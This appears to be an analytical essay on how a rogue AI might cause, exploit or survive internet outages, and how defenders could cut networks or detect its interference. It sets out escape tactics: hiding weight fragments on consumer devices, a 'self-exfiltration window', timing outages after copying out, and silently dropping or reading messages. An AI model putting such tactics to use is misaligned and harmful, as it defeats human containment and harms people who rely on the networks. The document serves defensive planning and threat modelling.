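Copies of an AI could work alone for a time if each had its own full set of weights, a power supply and a plan that did not need updating. Copies of one model have an advantage over people because they will often make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. But a copy in Frankfurt would not know whether engineers had found the one in Ohio, and the copies' plans could diverge as they learned different things.

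Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI that takes a more patient approach. Before people contain it, the AI hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts it once people relax their guard. He expects an AI running this way to be extremely slow. It would also need the network back, so it could survive a cut this way but not operate during one.

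Private links could keep data centres connected while public networks were down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) notes that large content companies often have their own fibre and even undersea cables, which bypass the public exchange points where networks meet. An AI could use these links if it controlled the equipment at both ends and the company's staff did not disconnect it. Private networks can also fail completely, as Facebook's did in 2021.

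The AI could also make the disruption selective, but it would need management access to the right carriers and an accurate map of its own traffic. Iran kept chosen users online by filtering traffic at a single gateway, whereas an AI would have to filter it across many carriers while their engineers worked against it. It could also misjudge what it depended on, as Facebook's engineers did. And if most traffic stopped, engineers could search for the AI by examining the traffic that remained.

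A brief cut would be easier for the AI to manage, because its copies would only have to wait for service to return. A few hours may be enough if the defenders are short of time, and accidental outages have lasted that long without anyone trying to prolong them. A brief cut is therefore probably the easiest way around the argument that an AI would hold back because it needs the networks too.

An AI close to its goal may no longer need the public network. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%.

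Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra says companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor software is their main limitation. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and points out that a robot that needs repairs every week is of little use. If manufacturers made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Even with steady growth, the date when an AI would have enough robots depends heavily on how many it needs and how long they last.

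An AI may not need to be fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over while still depending on people for important physical work. An AI that needed only a few more hours to do something irreversible might also accept damage that it would otherwise avoid.

The restraint argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI would cause a long, total outage while it still relied on rented computers, but a much weaker reason to expect no outage at all.

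### What three kinds of AI would lose

| The AI | Total cut | Regional cut | Selective blocking of its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one data centre | Money, helpers and any chance to copy itself elsewhere, though it runs while it has power | The same if the data centre is in the region, otherwise little | Little, if its own link stays up |
| Spread over many clouds | Contact between copies, and the ability to rent more servers | Contact with copies and helpers in the region | Little, unless the block hits a service it relies on |
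| With its own hardware and robots | Contact between distant sites, and any supplies it still orders from people | Contact with its sites in the region | Almost nothing |

The AI with its own hardware and robots is hypothetical, and it would lose the least from any of these cuts. The AI in one data centre faces the hardest trade-off between stopping people from organising and keeping the fast connection it needs to escape. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that such an AI is relatively easy to shut down, which gives it a strong reason to disrupt human coordination. Gruetzemacher calls this stage, when a capable system is out of human control but has no backup sites yet, the "self-exfiltration window".

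A total cut would trap the AI if it came before the AI had finished copying itself elsewhere, so the AI would do better to cause the outage afterwards. A large unexplained transfer out of a data centre could therefore be an earlier warning than the loss of phone service. On a fast link the transfer might last only 80 seconds, so an automatic limit on outgoing data would be more useful than an engineer monitoring traffic.

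### When people cut the network

People might also want to cut the network to stop an AI from spreading. In a study for RAND, Vermeer considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. The study covers nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics, a global internet shutdown, and other AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power.

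The nuclear option would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with strong pulses. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack, and the pulses could wreck the power grid that people would need to respond. The hunting programs would do less damage, but they are speculative, and a program strong enough to win might itself escape control.

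Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet. In the first, the largest backbone networks all withdraw their BGP routes at almost the same time. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

The second is to shut down the DNS root servers. Vermeer thinks this may be more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries. Stored answers would keep many domain names working at first, but he expects most lookups to fail after a day. An AI could keep a list of numerical addresses, which few people could do. A DNS shutdown might therefore hurt the defenders more than the AI.

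The third is to disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This would make it harder for the AI to copy itself, but it could still send short instructions over the remaining domestic lines, satellites and private links.

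Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and Vermeer points out that they would have to coordinate this without the internet. Gruetzemacher adds that they would need to keep the restrictions in place until the AI was gone, because lifting them early would let it start again. He expects that a disruption lasting days would cause severe shortages as supply chains failed.

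Whether a cut helps the AI overall depends on which side it slows more. In the earlier example of the forty sites, the AI needed 120 hours. Suppose the defenders have noticed the threat and decided what to do after 84 hours, but need another 40 to shut everything down. They would finish four hours too late.

If cutting the network halves the AI's speed, the remaining 36 hours become 72. The defenders, who need 40 hours with the network, then succeed if working without it adds less than 32. Staff who already have printed instructions and a satellite phone might manage that. If organisers have to send a courier to each site in a dozen countries, the cut could easily delay the defenders by more than the 36 hours it adds.

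Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. He was considering the worst case and set aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better if people knew where the AI was. Gruetzemacher also thinks a partial network shutdown could disrupt an AI, although the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere.

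Turning off the AI may not undo what it has done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people and other systems may already have acted on its output. For instance, if an AI has tricked a carrier into deleting its own backups, shutting down the AI will not restore them.

The officials in the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran wanted to disconnect vulnerable systems but did not know which ones, or whether they could shut down some without shutting down all of them. They would also have needed the owners of affected networks to tell them how the AI was behaving, and a hasty cut could sever contact with those owners. Their preferred response also depended on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to confront it, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help quickly. They thought suspect data centres were worth isolating whoever was to blame.

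Automatic cut-offs would save time but create another risk. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, and wants the cut-offs to disconnect by default if compromised. That default makes sense against a runaway system, but it would also mean an attacker could cause an outage by tampering with the cut-off.

Some measures could limit an AI's access to resources without cutting off anyone's phone service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests stronger identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites where people find online work. These checks would make it harder for an AI to rent servers, move money and hire helpers. An AI could get around them with a stolen account or a willing accomplice, but they would do the defenders much less harm than a shutdown.

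### Noticing an AI that leaves the network on

An AI that leaves the networks running keeps all its own links. It can read messages, as the Salt Typhoon hackers did, and delay or drop the few that matter most. This looks like the best choice for an AI spread across many cloud services, at least until people come close to shutting it down.

Defenders could look for such interference by sending test messages. Suppose an AI drops 5% of the messages between two ministries and can't tell tests from real ones. The chance that all of *n* tests get through is 0.95ⁿ, so with 60 tests there is about a 95% chance that at least one is lost. Ordinary faults also lose messages, so the ministries would need to know the normal loss rate. If the AI targets only one official, the tests have to go to and from that official.

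Numbering the real messages would help too. If two offices number everything they send and compare lists in person once a day, a missing message shows up as a gap in the numbers. Carriers can compare their routers' settings with a copy kept offline, preferably on a computer outside the management system.

Interception is harder to detect because every message still arrives. Defenders could mention a false meeting place on one channel and see whether anyone watches the place or interferes with phones nearby. If somebody does, the channel or one of the people using it is probably compromised. No reaction would prove little, because a careful AI might recognise the trap or choose to wait.

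An AI's need for resources may also reveal it. Cotra suggests watching for attempts to become more self-sufficient, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using internet addresses to trace the machines an AI is running on. Tracing works best while the AI is communicating, so defenders who suspect an AI is active may also want to leave the network running until they have found its copies.
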